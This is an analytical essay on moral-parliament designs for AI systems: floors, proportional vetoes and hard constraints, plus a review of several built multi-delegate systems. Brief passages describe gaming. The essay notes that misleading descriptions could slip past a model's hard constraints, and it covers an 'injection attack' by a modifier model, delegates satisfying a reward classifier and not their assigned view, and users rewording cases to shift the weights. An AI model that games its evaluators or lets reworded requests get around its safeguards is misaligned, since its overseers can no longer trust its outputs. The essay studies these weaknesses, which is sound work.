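Pelc (2025) found that religiosity and type of moral reasoning were both significant factors in people's attitudes to moral trade, including trade over morally fraught issues. Pelc considers moral trade a promising way to improve welfare in polarised societies but emphasises that the design of the exchange matters. Asking people only which moral theory they endorse would not reveal which acts they refuse to trade, so designers would have to ask about those separately.

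## How can a minority view be protected when context lowers its weight?

A floor or a veto can protect a minority view without requiring its delegates to trade. A floor is a minimum weight that a view keeps in every context. A veto is the power to block an option regardless of how the other delegates vote.

How much influence a view loses when its weight falls depends on how the parliament makes decisions. In a lottery, FROBO's utilitarians have a 60% chance of winning at their base weight and a 13% chance after the product rule discounts their hurried forecasts. Under majority voting against a single rival, they lose every vote once they fall to 49 seats, so losing more seats makes no difference.

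A minority view's supporters have no grounds to object to a lower weight if their forecasts are no better than guesses. But the engineer may have guessed the value of a feature, counted the same doubt twice, or classified too many decisions as hurried. A floor, or minimum weight, protects a view against such mistakes, but it is too high if it gives much influence to verdicts that tests have shown to be worthless. Context does not cause a low base weight. If 4% of people hold a view, a weight of 0.04 is its proportional share, and giving it more requires a separate reason.

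Szabo and Modgil don't allow a contextual feature to be zero, but this gives a view little protection. With a feature of 0.001, the product rule gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.0006 and deontology 0.4, so utilitarianism has about 0.15% of the total. In a parliament of a hundred delegates, that share rounds to zero seats. Newberry and Ord note that a larger parliament can accommodate fractions of a delegate, but one or two utilitarians among a thousand delegates would have almost no bargaining power.

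### Three kinds of floor

The simplest floor is a fixed minimum *f*. With *f* = 0.2, FROBO's utilitarianism rises from 0.13 to 0.2 and deontology falls from 0.87 to 0.8. The engineer has to take the extra weight from views above the floor. If she raised utilitarianism to 0.2 and rescaled both weights to sum to 1, utilitarianism would fall back below the floor, to 0.2/1.07, or about 0.19. With three views, she may need more than one round. If the weights are 0.05, 0.21 and 0.74, raising the first to 0.2 and shrinking the other two in proportion leaves the second with 0.18, so she has to raise that one too, and the third gets 0.6.

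A fixed minimum treats all weights below it alike. Whether a view's adjusted weight is 0.19 or 0.001, it gets 0.2. A blend preserves the difference. If there are *n* views and a view's adjusted weight is *w*, its new weight is

*f* + (1 − *nf*) × *w*.

Every view gets *f*, and the adjusted weights divide the remainder. For FROBO, this gives utilitarianism 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.13, or about 0.28, and deontology 0.72. The results add up to 1 if *f* is no more than 1/*n*. The drawback is that a blend changes the weights even when context has lowered none of them. In a calm decision, for example, utilitarianism would get 0.56 instead of its base weight of 0.6.

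A relative floor guarantees each view a fraction of its own base weight. If the fraction is one-half, utilitarianism never falls below 0.3 and deontology never falls below 0.2. This kind of floor fits the purpose of the insurance best, because it limits how far context can lower a view's weight and never raises that weight above its base.

The table applies the same weights to both rooms. Its last column shows how many times larger utilitarianism's stakes must be than deontology's for utilitarianism to win under MEC.

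| Floor | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Stakes needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.87 | 6.7 times |
| Fixed minimum of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 times |
| Blend with *f* = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 2.6 times |
| Half the base weight | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.3 times |

If the stakes are equal, none of these floors changes FROBO's choice under MEC or majority voting, because utilitarianism still has less than half the weight. The floors would help utilitarianism in a lottery or a negotiation.

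The engineer could also base the size of a relative floor on how much she doubts the adjustment. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *r* that the adjustment is mistaken and the base weights should stand. She can then average the two sets of weights, giving each view *r* times its base weight plus (1 − *r*) times its adjusted weight. If *r* is one-half, utilitarianism gets a weight of 0.37, and its weight can't fall below 0.3 in any context.

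The Treaty on European Union guarantees every member state at least six seats in the European Parliament and allows no state more than 96. Malta has six of the 720 seats in the parliament elected in 2024, although a proportional share would be about one. A Maltese member represents roughly a ninth as many people as a German member.

People usually defend this arrangement by saying that member states have claims of their own, apart from their population. This is harder to say of a moral view. If weights are headcounts, the claims belong to the people who hold the view, and a fixed minimum gives some people more influence than others. If weights measure one person's confidence, nobody has a claim. A relative floor avoids this problem because it starts from each view's actual support.

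### Splitting a view to collect more floors

Fixed minimums also let supporters increase a view's weight by splitting it into several versions, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the floor is 0.05 and a view has a weight of 0.04, which the floor raises to 0.05. If its supporters present it as four versions with 0.01 each, the floor raises each version to 0.05, for a total of 0.20. If all the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1, the four versions still have about 0.17.

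Newberry and Ord see an advantage in having delegates vote as individuals, since it makes no difference whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or nine represent each of ten varieties. A floor for each view removes that advantage, because splitting a view into ten varieties would give it ten floors. The European Union avoids this problem because a region can't gain the six-seat minimum just by declaring independence. It would first have to join as a new member, which requires the agreement of every existing one. Dividing a moral view requires no such agreement.

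A relative floor solves the problem for weights adjusted by the product rule. If the floor is half of a view's weight before adjustment, the undivided view is guaranteed 0.02 and its four versions are guaranteed 0.005 each, which is the same total. However, a guaranteed weight of 0.02 gives the view little protection.

If the engineer wants to give small views more than that, she could assign one floor to each family of similar views, such as versions of a view that rank the present options identically. Supporters might then invent a trivial disagreement to qualify for two floors. Or she could restrict the floor to views with a base weight of at least 0.03. The view with 0.04 would lose its floor if it split. However, a view with 0.12 could still split into four eligible parts and receive a total of 0.20, and a view with 0.029 would get no protection.

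### Blocking an option

A floor on a view's weight preserves some influence but doesn't rule out any particular result. A view with a guaranteed fifth of the seats can still lose every vote, even on something its supporters consider monstrous. In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) recommend vetoes when the main concern is to avoid leaving any minority with an outcome it finds untenable.

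An absolute veto lets any view block any option it forbids. If Kira's four moral views had this power, they would block every dinner option, because three of them forbid the pork pie, two forbid the linguine and two forbid the curry. Human Welfare would block the curry merely because Kira would enjoy the pie more.

Restricting vetoes to grave objections works better in Kira's case. The objections to the curry are slight because they concern only her enjoyment. Animal Welfare has a grave objection to both the pie and the linguine, so only the curry is left. But delegates would gain by calling every objection grave, so the designers would have to list each view's grave wrongs in advance. Even an honest list wouldn't be enough if the parliament included the theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. Growing lentils kills insects, so that theory's delegates would veto the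 curry too, along with almost everything else Kira might do.

The designers could instead limit the number of vetoes. A view with a tenth of the weight might get one veto for every ten decisions. That would stop the insect theory's delegates from controlling Kira's life. But as with saved votes, the delegates would have to guess whether something worse is coming.

### Moulin's proportional veto

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed rationing vetoes within a single decision. Each group of voters can block a share of the options that roughly matches its share of the electorate. As *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) states the rule, a group with a share α of the voters can veto

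⌈α*m*⌉ − 1

of *m* options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Share of the weight | Vetoes among 10 options | Vetoes among 2 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.87 | 8 | 1 |

The formula always gives a number smaller than α*m*. Since the views' shares add up to 1, their separate vetoes add up to less than *m*, and at least one option survives. A coalition of views with a combined share α can also block an option if its members all prefer the same set of other options to it and that set makes up more than 1 − α of the list. Moulin proved that at least one option survives even when every possible coalition blocks every option it can. The surviving options are called the proportional veto core.

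Under Moulin's rule, a coalition can veto an option only if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example in which two voters rank three options in opposite orders, with *b* in the middle for both. Each vetoes her last choice. If they could also veto *b* together because each prefers something else to it, no option would be left. Moulin's rule doesn't allow this because they prefer different options to *b*, so *b* survives as a compromise.

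The rule can also handle unequal weights. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) uses a general definition in which both voters and options have weights, so an engineer could enter the weights of moral views directly. Splitting a view into several versions gives it no advantage, because the versions can always form a coalition with the same total weight as the original view.

She would still have to choose whether to allocate vetoes by base weight or adjusted weight. If FROBO had ten options and used adjusted weights, a hurried forecast would cut the utilitarians' vetoes from five to one. She could instead allocate vetoes by base weight and let the adjusted weights choose among the options that survive. The utilitarians would strike out their five worst options and the deontologists their three worst, leaving at least two. Context could then affect the choice, but the utilitarians would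 never be left with an option from the bottom half of their ranking. This is a good arrangement if the adjustment is doubtful, but if the forecasts really are worthless, the utilitarians would be striking out five options more or less at random.

### Who writes the list of options

When there are only two options, the proportional veto lets only a majority block one. It therefore gives FROBO's utilitarians no protection in the burning hospital case, whether they have 13% of the weight or 40%.

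Someone could change that by adding near-duplicate options. Suppose an engineer replaces "go left" with nine slightly different ways of going left, so that FROBO has ten options. The utilitarians, with 13% of the weight, use their one veto on the right-hand room. The deontologists, with 87%, can veto only eight of the nine ways of going left, so FROBO takes the ninth and the utilitarians get the outcome they wanted.

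Weighting the options prevents this. A coalition blocks an option when its own weight exceeds 1 minus the weight of the options it prefers. If the nine variants together count for one-half and the right-hand room counts for the other half, each coalition needs a weight above 0.5 to block what the other prefers. The deontologists have 0.87, so they block every way of going left, while the utilitarians have 0.13 and cannot block the right-hand room.

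Votes can supply the options' weights. In *k-Approval Veto* (2025), Kızılkaya and Kempe weight each option by how many voters rank it among their top *k*. A small *k* favours majorities. When *k* equals the number of options, every option has equal weight and the rule becomes Moulin's, which protects minorities more. With *k* = 1, an option that is nobody's first choice has no weight, so an option that every voter ranks below it can still tie for first place. Rossi prevents this violation of unanimity by adding a small amount to every option's weight and rescaling, which is the same arithmetic as a blend floor.

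### Vetoes over an AI system's policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the proportional veto to AI systems that serve people with different goals. A policy specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. There are infinitely many policies, so the paper measures a group's share of them by volume. Its algorithm lets each of *n* people in turn strike out slightly less than 1/*n* of the whole space, starting with the policies that are worst for that person. It then selects the remaining policy with the highest total score. The vetoes need no common scale, because they depend only on how each person ranks the policies. The paper tests several other rules in a simulation of warehouse monitoring, but not this one.

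Choosing a whole policy at once lets a minority view veto some policies even if each decision has only two options, but it can also give that view too much influence. Suppose FROBO expects ten choices between two rooms, and its utilitarians and deontologists disagree about all ten and care equally about each. There are 1,024 possible policies. With 13% of the weight, the utilitarians can veto 133 of them, which is enough to exclude the 56 that give them fewer than three wins. The deontologists can exclude every policy that gives the utilitarians more than three. The utilitarians therefore win three of the ten decisions. With the same weight, they would win 44 out of a hundred.

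This happens because most plans divide the decisions almost evenly, so a small number of vetoes removes all the lopsided ones. Measuring by volume doesn't help, because the utilitarians can expect about four wins in ten if FROBO's policies may include tossing coins. An engineer could avoid the distortion by giving equal weight to each possible number of wins, from none to ten, rather than to each plan. The utilitarians would then win one decision in ten, which is close to their share.

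The choice of measure also matters in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, where Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) apply the proportional veto to statements written by language models, such as those from the Habermas machine. This 2024 system drafts statements for a divided group and selects among them with the Schulze voting rule. Suppose it drafts 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If voters consider the neutral summaries interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins under Schulze. Under the proportional veto, even a small minority could block the insult, because it makes up only 1% of the drafts.

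Chooi and colleagues simulated 100 voters and 100 statements on each of six political topics, then gave each voting rule a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements. For each winning statement, they measured the share of voters one would have to ignore in every coalition so that no coalition in the full electorate could veto it. The average was at most 0.14% on every topic for a rule that selects from the veto core of the sample. It was between 0.3% and 1.1% for Schulze, and between 1.3% and 8.7% for plurality voting, which did worse than picking a statement at random. The voters were language models playing personas, so the figures are limited evidence about people, but the standard voting rules ranked in the same order on real preference data.

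Asking a language model to write a compromise was less dependable than the veto rule. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the model's statements on abortion averaged 28% when it was given only the topic and 11% when it was also given descriptions of the voters. The average for the veto rule was 0.13%.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) consider which options a society should permit, with guardrails for AI systems as one application. Voters rank the options and say which ones they accept, and no voter can help to block an option she accepts. In a moral parliament, that rule would stop delegates from tactically vetoing options they find tolerable. They also propose a stronger veto, under which *s* voters out of *n* can exclude up to *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. With this veto, 13% of voters could exclude 15% of the options, 40% could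 exclude two-thirds, and half could exclude all of them.

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends Moulin's guarantee to choosing a set of options, which is relevant to an AI system that proposes several answers.

### Deadlock, inaction and tiny views

Dong and colleagues allow the list of permitted options to be empty, which may be acceptable for guardrails but isn't for a robot in a fire. They cite Moulin's result that a proportional share is the most veto power a rule can give groups without sometimes excluding every option. Any stronger veto needs a fallback for when that happens, and the fallback gives power to whichever view likes it best, as the disagreement point does in bargaining.

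The usual fallback is to do nothing, so vetoes tend to favour the status quo. If the delegates for FROBO's two views block both rooms, FROBO will stand in the corridor while both burn. A partial remedy is to let delegates block inaction like any other option. Both delegates prefer saving the patient to standing in the corridor, so under Moulin's rule together they can block inaction. The bias towards inaction is easier to defend when waiting does little harm and the proposed act is irreversible, but in a fire, waiting is irreversible too.

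A veto can also let a view with very little weight decide the outcome. An extreme case is maximin, which Szabo and colleagues discuss and reject. It ignores the weights and selects the action whose lowest score under any view is highest. In their firefighting example, deontology would decide even if only one person in a million were a deontologist, because it gives both rooms their lowest scores. The proportional veto avoids this because a view with no more than 1/*m* of the weight can't block anything alone. Such a view needs other views with the same objection, and if none share it, the view has no protection.

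### Prohibitions in developers' constitutions

Some AI developers already publish prohibitions that resemble absolute vetoes. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a short list of "hard constraints", which forbid Claude, for example, to help create weapons capable of mass casualties or to generate child sexual abuse material. The constitution tells Claude to treat these constraints as limits on what it may do rather than weigh them against other considerations, so no change in weights could justify violating one.

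The constraints avoid deadlock because they restrict only Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same things, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. This biases Claude towards inaction, although the constitution acknowledges that refusing can have serious downsides.

Context still affects whether a constraint applies. The constitution reserves the hard constraints for flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. It leaves less clear cases to overall judgement. A misleading description of a request could therefore get around a prohibition, even though no argument could outweigh it. OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec has "root" rules that neither developers nor users can override, but the model still has to judge whether a request falls under them.

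These prohibitions do little for minority views. The developer writes the list and can revise it, and delegates can't veto anything else. Nearly every moral view condemns most of the listed acts. The prohibitions don't protect a vegetarian's objection to pork or a pacifist's objection to conventional weapons research, so those views would still need a floor or a share of the vetoes.

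## How have such schemes been built as AI systems?

Researchers have built several AI systems in which delegates for rival moral views influence a single decision. In most of them, the delegates vote, a formula averages their scores, or another model merges their answers into one. To bargain, a delegate must also be able to turn down a proposal and to concede one thing in return for another. The earlier systems kept the delegates' weights fixed. Some newer ones recalculate them for each situation, but not for the reasons that Szabo and Modgil give.

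### Voting with fixed credences

Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Their delegates are reward functions. The utilitarian one subtracts a point for each person harmed. The deontological one subtracts points only for harm that the agent causes, and more for pushing someone than for diverting a trolley. The designer sets the credences, which don't change with the situation.

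In Nash voting, the first of their two methods, each theory has the same budget of votes for a whole episode and can use it for or against any action at any step. The program multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory learns the votes that serve it best against the other's votes, and the two cannot make agreements, so this is not Nash bargaining despite the name.

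One of the test problems has an obvious compromise. With ten people in the trolley's path, the scores are:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option for both theories. But under Nash voting, the theory with slightly more credence spends its whole budget on its favourite option, and the other cannot outvote it. The trained agents almost never diverted the trolley, whatever the credences. They diverted it occasionally after Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory against opponents it couldn't predict. The result of Nash voting also didn't depend on the number of lives at stake when an episode contained only one dilemma. With two dilemmas per episode, the theories learned to save votes when the first had low stakes,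 much like the committee members in Casella's scheme.

The second method, variance voting, rules out tactical voting. The program estimates the expected reward of each action under each theory, divides each theory's estimates by their typical spread, and adds them up, weighted by the credences. This method did choose compromises and respond to the stakes. But as with other kinds of statistical rescaling, the presence of an option that no theory favors can change the decision.

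Ecoffet and Lehman show the problem by adding a "doomsday" button, the worst option on both theories, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Suppose an agent can divert a trolley from a group towards one person, and that the group has two members half the time and eight the rest. Diverting scores −1 on both theories. Doing nothing scores 0 for deontology and minus the size of the group for utilitarianism. Without the button, the spreads are 2.5 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. When eight people are in danger, utilitarianism favours diverting by 7/2.5 = 2.8 and deontology favours doing nothing by 1/0.5 = 2, so the agent diverts if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 42%. With the button, the spreads rise to about 140 and 4.5, the margins shrink to 0.05 and 0.22, and the agent diverts only if that credence exceeds 82%.

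Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents under many different credences, so that a designer can change the credences later without retraining. An engineer could use this to supply context-dependent weights. But each theory's future reward is estimated as if the current credences will continue, so the estimates would be wrong if the weights changed from step to step.

### Scoring and rewriting answers

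Delegates built from language models can judge cases described in words. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. They gave the three models equal weight in every case, divided each model's scores by their standard deviation, and applied MEC. On short everyday scenarios, the combination agreed with ordinary moral judgements 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the virtue model alone, 76.5% for the utilitarian model and 71.5% for the deontological model.

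Dividing by the standard deviation can discard the information that MEC is supposed to use. If the calculation covers only two actions, the difference between their scores becomes the same size for every model, however small or large it was before. With three equally weighted models, the result is then a majority vote.

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a system closer to a negotiation. Each delegate consists of three language models. A generator writes an answer to a moral question, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores any answer from 0 to 1 for its fit with the delegate's theory. With three delegates, each answer passes through the modifiers of the other two. The evaluators then score the three results, and the system selects the answer with the highest credence-weighted total.

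In one example, twenty people on a desert island have to divide a limited supply of food. The deontologist proposes equal shares, the utilitarian proposes more for those who can contribute most to the group's survival, and the virtue ethicist proposes giving food to the needy. After two rounds of rewriting, one answer is to give everyone food in proportion to their caloric needs and tell them not to lie about those needs.

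The modifiers would learn from rewards, which they receive when their own evaluator scores the rewritten answer highly and when the evaluators as a group do. A modifier also gets a bonus for producing the winning answer, but only if its own evaluator's score passes a threshold. This condition is meant to discourage "people pleasers". But a modifier cannot reject an answer or ask for a concession on another question. The final step is MEC with scores capped at 1. Ouwerx and colleagues suggest tailoring the weights to the setting in which people use the parliament, but offer no method.

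They tested only the evaluators. They showed the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for each theory, then asked them to score 20 new answers in the same way. For comparison, they asked the same chatbots, without examples, for one score covering all three theories. Separate scores reduced the total squared error from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT.

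The comparison was uneven because a single score cannot match three different human scores. For a test answer holding that lying is wrong even when it hurts nobody, the human scores were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. A single score has a squared error of at least 0.45 on that question, however good the chatbot's judgement. The separate evaluators were still off by 0.22 to 0.25 in a typical case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

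### Weights taken from the user

In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), Dognin, Rios and colleagues at IBM made the weights depend on who is asking. They fine-tuned five copies of a 12-billion-parameter language model to act as delegates, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These values come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of why people's moral judgements differ. Each user has a "moral profile", a list of numbers for how strongly she holds each value. Another model, the aggregator, combines the delegates' answers into a single reply, using the user's question and profile.

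Dognin and colleagues define the profile as a description of the user, not the situation. Someone who cares more about fairness than loyalty has the same weights whether she asks about a friend's secret or a hospital's waiting list. The profile also has no guaranteed effect on the reply. The paper formally defines the best reply as the one that maximises a sum of the five values weighted by the profile, but the aggregator learned instead to reproduce reference answers from the Moral Integrity Corpus. A weight of 0.6 on fairness is an input that the model may or may not use.

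Dognin and colleagues compared the systems' replies with reference answers using ROUGE, a measure of shared words and phrases, and the trained aggregator tended to score highest. Unlike its rivals, however, it had learned from 91,000 examples in the same collection. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Llama 2 chatbot to merge the five delegates' answers, its replies scored lowest. The trained aggregator's higher scores may therefore have come mostly from practice at imitating the reference answers. Dognin and colleagues report no test of whether a different profile would have produced a different reply.

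### Weights taken from agreement

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes a more recent system, in which the weights change with every situation the agent meets. Its five delegates are all GPT-4o-mini, given different prompts to represent consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. In each situation, each delegate reasons in words and then divides a total probability of 1 among the available actions. A formula merges the five sets of probabilities into a reward for each action. A reinforcement-learning agent trains on those rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from what it had already learned about its main task. The delegates are used only during training.

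The formula comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors, some of which may be faulty. It has four steps:

1. Measure how far each delegate's probabilities are from those of every other delegate, and take the average. The delegate's credibility is 1 divided by that average.
2. Multiply the credibility by a number that is larger when the delegate spreads its probability more evenly over the actions.
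3. Rescale the results to add up to 1, and use them as weights to average the delegates' probabilities.
4. Combine this average with itself four times by a rule that multiplies probabilities, which amounts to raising each one to the fifth power and rescaling.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Four delegates give A a probability of 0.7, and the fifth gives it 0.3. Each of the four agrees with three others and differs from one, so its average distance is a quarter of the fifth delegate's. The credibilities are in the ratio 4:4:4:4:1, and the second step changes nothing because all five are equally undecided. The dissenter therefore gets 1/17 of the weight, or about 6%, instead of the 20% it would get with equal weights.

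The second step then gives a dissenting view less weight the more certain it is. If the dissenter were certain that B was right, its weight would fall to about 3%. An absolute prohibition found in only one view would therefore have the least influence.

This rule makes sense for thermometers, since one that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but a moral view in that position may still be correct, and its supporters may still have a claim to be heard. In a parliament it would keep its seats. The rule also rewards duplication. Two equally undecided delegates who disagree get half the weight each, but if someone adds a copy of the first, the first and its copy together get 80%.

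Dubey and colleagues tested the system on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk and should pass the crying babies, whom it soothes, but avoid the sleeping ones, whom it would wake. The trained robot did this almost perfectly, although it didn't always find an ideal path, and a reward written by hand worked better. In the second, a car drives along a five-lane road and can rescue elderly women trapped in traffic by driving through their positions, but may hit other cars. The handwritten reward produced the most rescues but also caused many collisions and lane changes. The delegates' rewards balanced rescues against these problems better. They also led to more rescues than simulated human feedback, under which the car rescued about ten women and had about four collisions.

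The researchers also tried a majority vote, a plain average and the highest probability that any delegate gave. Their formula did best on most of the ethical goals, but not on avoiding lane changes. With only two tasks, this is weak evidence for a weighting rule, particularly as neither involves a minority view that deserves protection.

### Weights taken from difference

In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) use the same five values as Dognin and colleagues and again fine-tune five copies of one 12-billion-parameter model. Their system merges pieces of the five delegates' answers. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, splits the answers into short moral claims, and the program forms every possible pair. A separate classifier scores each pair on each of the five values. The program then combines the five sets of scores in 104 ways,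 keeps the five combinations that differ most from the rest, and repeats the process for up to six rounds. Finally, GPT-4.1-nano turns the top-ranked pair into a reply.

Some of the combinations weight the values equally. Others use weights that depend on "cognitive diversity", which the program recalculates for each question. To measure it, the program sorts each value's scores from highest to lowest and compares the resulting curves, ignoring which claims received which scores. If three claims score 1, 0.5 and 0 on fairness and 0, 0.5 and 1 on loyalty, the curves are identical and the diversity is zero, even though the claims rank in opposite orders on the two values.

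Wu and colleagues use a figure skating example to show what such weights can do. Three judges score eight skaters. Two give the eighth skater a perfect 10, but the third manipulates the result by giving her 7 and everyone else at least 9.4. Adding up the scores puts her last, while adding up the ranks puts her second. Wu and colleagues present this as a case where using ranks limits manipulation and the curves reveal it.

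But the third judge's curve is also the most unusual, so the formula that weights scores by diversity would give the manipulator about 47% of the weight. The formula for ranks divides by diversity instead, and would give it about 22%. Neither figure depends on how many people share the judge's standards or how reliable the judge is.

On 11,375 test questions, the system scored 0.9098 on BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference answer. The best single delegate scored 0.8663, a later version of the IBM system 0.8754, and a version with only one round of combination 0.9007. A two-round debate, in which each delegate read the other four answers and revised its own, scored 0.8698.

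The paper's own checks give reason for caution about these numbers. When Wu and colleagues picked a pair of claims at random instead of using the weights, the reply still scored 0.8827. That is higher than the debate and every single delegate, and random selection alone achieved more than a third of the system's improvement over the best delegate. Replies made from two pairs scored lower than replies made from one, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to the reference answers being short, so part of the gain may come from brevity. They acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture alignment with values and that human evaluation is still needed.

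### Why none of this is bargaining

| System | Source of the weights | Does context change them? | How it reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoffet and Lehman | Designer's credences | No | Votes |
| Takeshita and colleagues | Equal for all theories | No | Weighted sum of scores |
| Ouwerx and colleagues | Designer's credences | No | Rewriting, then highest weighted score |
| Dognin and colleagues | User's moral profile | Only when the user changes | A model merges the answers |
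| Dubey and colleagues | Agreement and indecision | Yes, in each situation | Average, then a reward for training |
| Wu and colleagues | Shape of the score curves | Yes, for each question | Selects two claims and merges them |

None of these systems has a disagreement point, so a delegate that dislikes the result has no fallback. They also don't let a delegate give way on one decision in return for support on another. Ouwerx and colleagues' modifiers come closest, since they earn rewards for finding wording that others accept.

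Bargaining could lead to different decisions, because the Nash formula favours compromises that a weighted sum may rank lower. An engineer could easily replace the sum with that formula, since Ouwerx and colleagues' evaluators already produce the scores it needs and a program could apply it without any conversation between delegates. The engineer would still have to choose a disagreement point, and trades across decisions would be harder to arrange.

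### Delegates with the same blind spots

Having five delegates protects against mistakes only if they make different ones. If each delegate misreads the facts of a case 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of the five gets the facts wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as a single delegate would be.

Dubey and colleagues describe an error of the second kind. GPT-4o-mini would identify that a sleeping baby lay to the robot's right and that waking it conflicted with its moral aims, but would sometimes go right anyway because that led towards the milk, even though going up would have led there too. A larger model, GPT-4o, handled a similar prompt better, so the mistake came from the underlying model's poor spatial reasoning and not from any of the five theories. The paper's weighting formula makes such mistakes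 harder to catch, because delegates that share an error agree with one another, and agreement raises their weight.

Replacing the underlying model also changed the results. With Llama 3.1 70B, the agent did well at driving but did not reliably reach the milk. Its moral priorities in a new setting might therefore depend as much on the choice of model as on the weights.

Delegates built from the same base model can still differ. Takeshita and colleagues' three models all started as copies of DeBERTa, yet combining them improved accuracy by about five percentage points over the best single model. Training them separately on different examples evidently led them to make partly different errors. Dubey and colleagues' delegates have less to set them apart, because only their prompts differ.

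An engineer could instead build each delegate on a different model. But then the utilitarian delegate might argue better than the deontologist merely because it runs on a more capable model. To check for this, the engineer could rotate the theories among the models and see whether the decisions change.

### Delegates who misstate their views

Giving a moral view a weight is useful only if its delegate represents that view. In Takeshita and colleagues' system, the utilitarian model learned from crowdworkers' judgements about the well-being of the person in each sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone affected. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and used the data because they knew of no other dataset based on ethical theories. Three doctoral students in philosophy later judged that the outputs of the utilitarian and virtue models fitted the corresponding theories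 in every case they assessed, and that the deontological model's did in 13 of 15. But those cases were simple comparisons and included no dilemmas.

The prompts in Dubey and colleagues' system group several theories under each delegate. The consequentialist's prompt includes both utilitarianism and ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. These two theories support opposite choices whenever helping others goes against one's own interests. The prompt doesn't specify how much each should count, so the weighting is left to GPT-4o-mini, and nobody sees the weights it uses. On the road, the agent that learned from the consequentialist alone tended to stay in its lane and made fewer rescues than the others, which is not what most consequentialists would expect.

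Even careful human scoring gives inconsistent targets. Ouwerx and colleagues' examples include two nearly identical answers saying that one should keep a promise even if something more important comes up. Under virtue ethics, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.6, a difference nearly as large as the evaluators' typical error.

Training can also make a delegate less faithful to the view it represents. Ouwerx and colleagues worry that a deontological modifier might recommend sacrificing one life to save five because the other evaluators would reward it. The threshold on their winning bonus helps only if the deontologist's own evaluator detects that the recommendation violates deontology. In Dognin and colleagues' system, the share of the loyalty delegate's answers classified as conforming to loyalty rose from 74% to 98% after training. But the same classifier had supplied the training rewards,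 so a delegate that had only learned to satisfy it would have scored just as well.

### Speaking order and eloquence

When delegates communicate in prose, their influence depends partly on how the reader responds to it. Dognin and colleagues' aggregator reads five answers and a list of weights. A low-weight value might affect the reply more than a high-weight one if its answer is longer and more confident, or if it comes last. This can't happen in Ecoffet and Lehman's system, which takes only numbers from the theories.

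Ouwerx and colleagues' procedure partly deals with speaking order by passing the answers round in a circle, so that each delegate is the last to rewrite exactly one of them. It does less about rhetoric. They describe an "injection attack" in which a modifier keeps the previous answer but calls it immoral and recommends its own. An evaluator that responds to familiar phrases might reward this text because it still contains the other delegate's proposal.

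In Wu and colleagues' debate, all five delegates had equal standing and saw each other's answers at the same time, so order mattered less. But the debate had no weights, so a value that most people hold had no advantage over one that few people hold, except what its delegate could gain by persuasion. After two rounds, the result was barely closer to the reference answers than the best delegate had been alone.

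An engineer could use two tests to measure how much the weights affect the reply. In the first, she keeps the weights fixed but shuffles the answers and rewrites them in plainer or more forceful prose. In the second, she keeps the answers fixed and changes the weights. If the reply changes more in the first test than in the second, the weights aren't controlling the decision.

### Changing the weights by describing the case differently

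If the weights depend on context, someone who wants a particular decision can describe the situation so that the delegates who oppose it count for less. With fixed weights, he could only influence the decision by changing how the delegates rate the options.

In Dubey and colleagues' formula, the two effects reinforce each other. Suppose again that each delegate gives 0.7 to the action it favours and 0.3 to the other. A misleading detail brings one more delegate round to A:

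| Delegates for A | Their joint weight | Weight of each opponent | Reward for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 69% | 15% | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.98 |

The detail changed only one delegate's position, but the remaining opponent lost more than half its weight because its ally left. In the published tests, a program generated the descriptions from the state of the simulation, so nobody could tamper with them. A household robot that relied on its owner's account of events would not have that protection.

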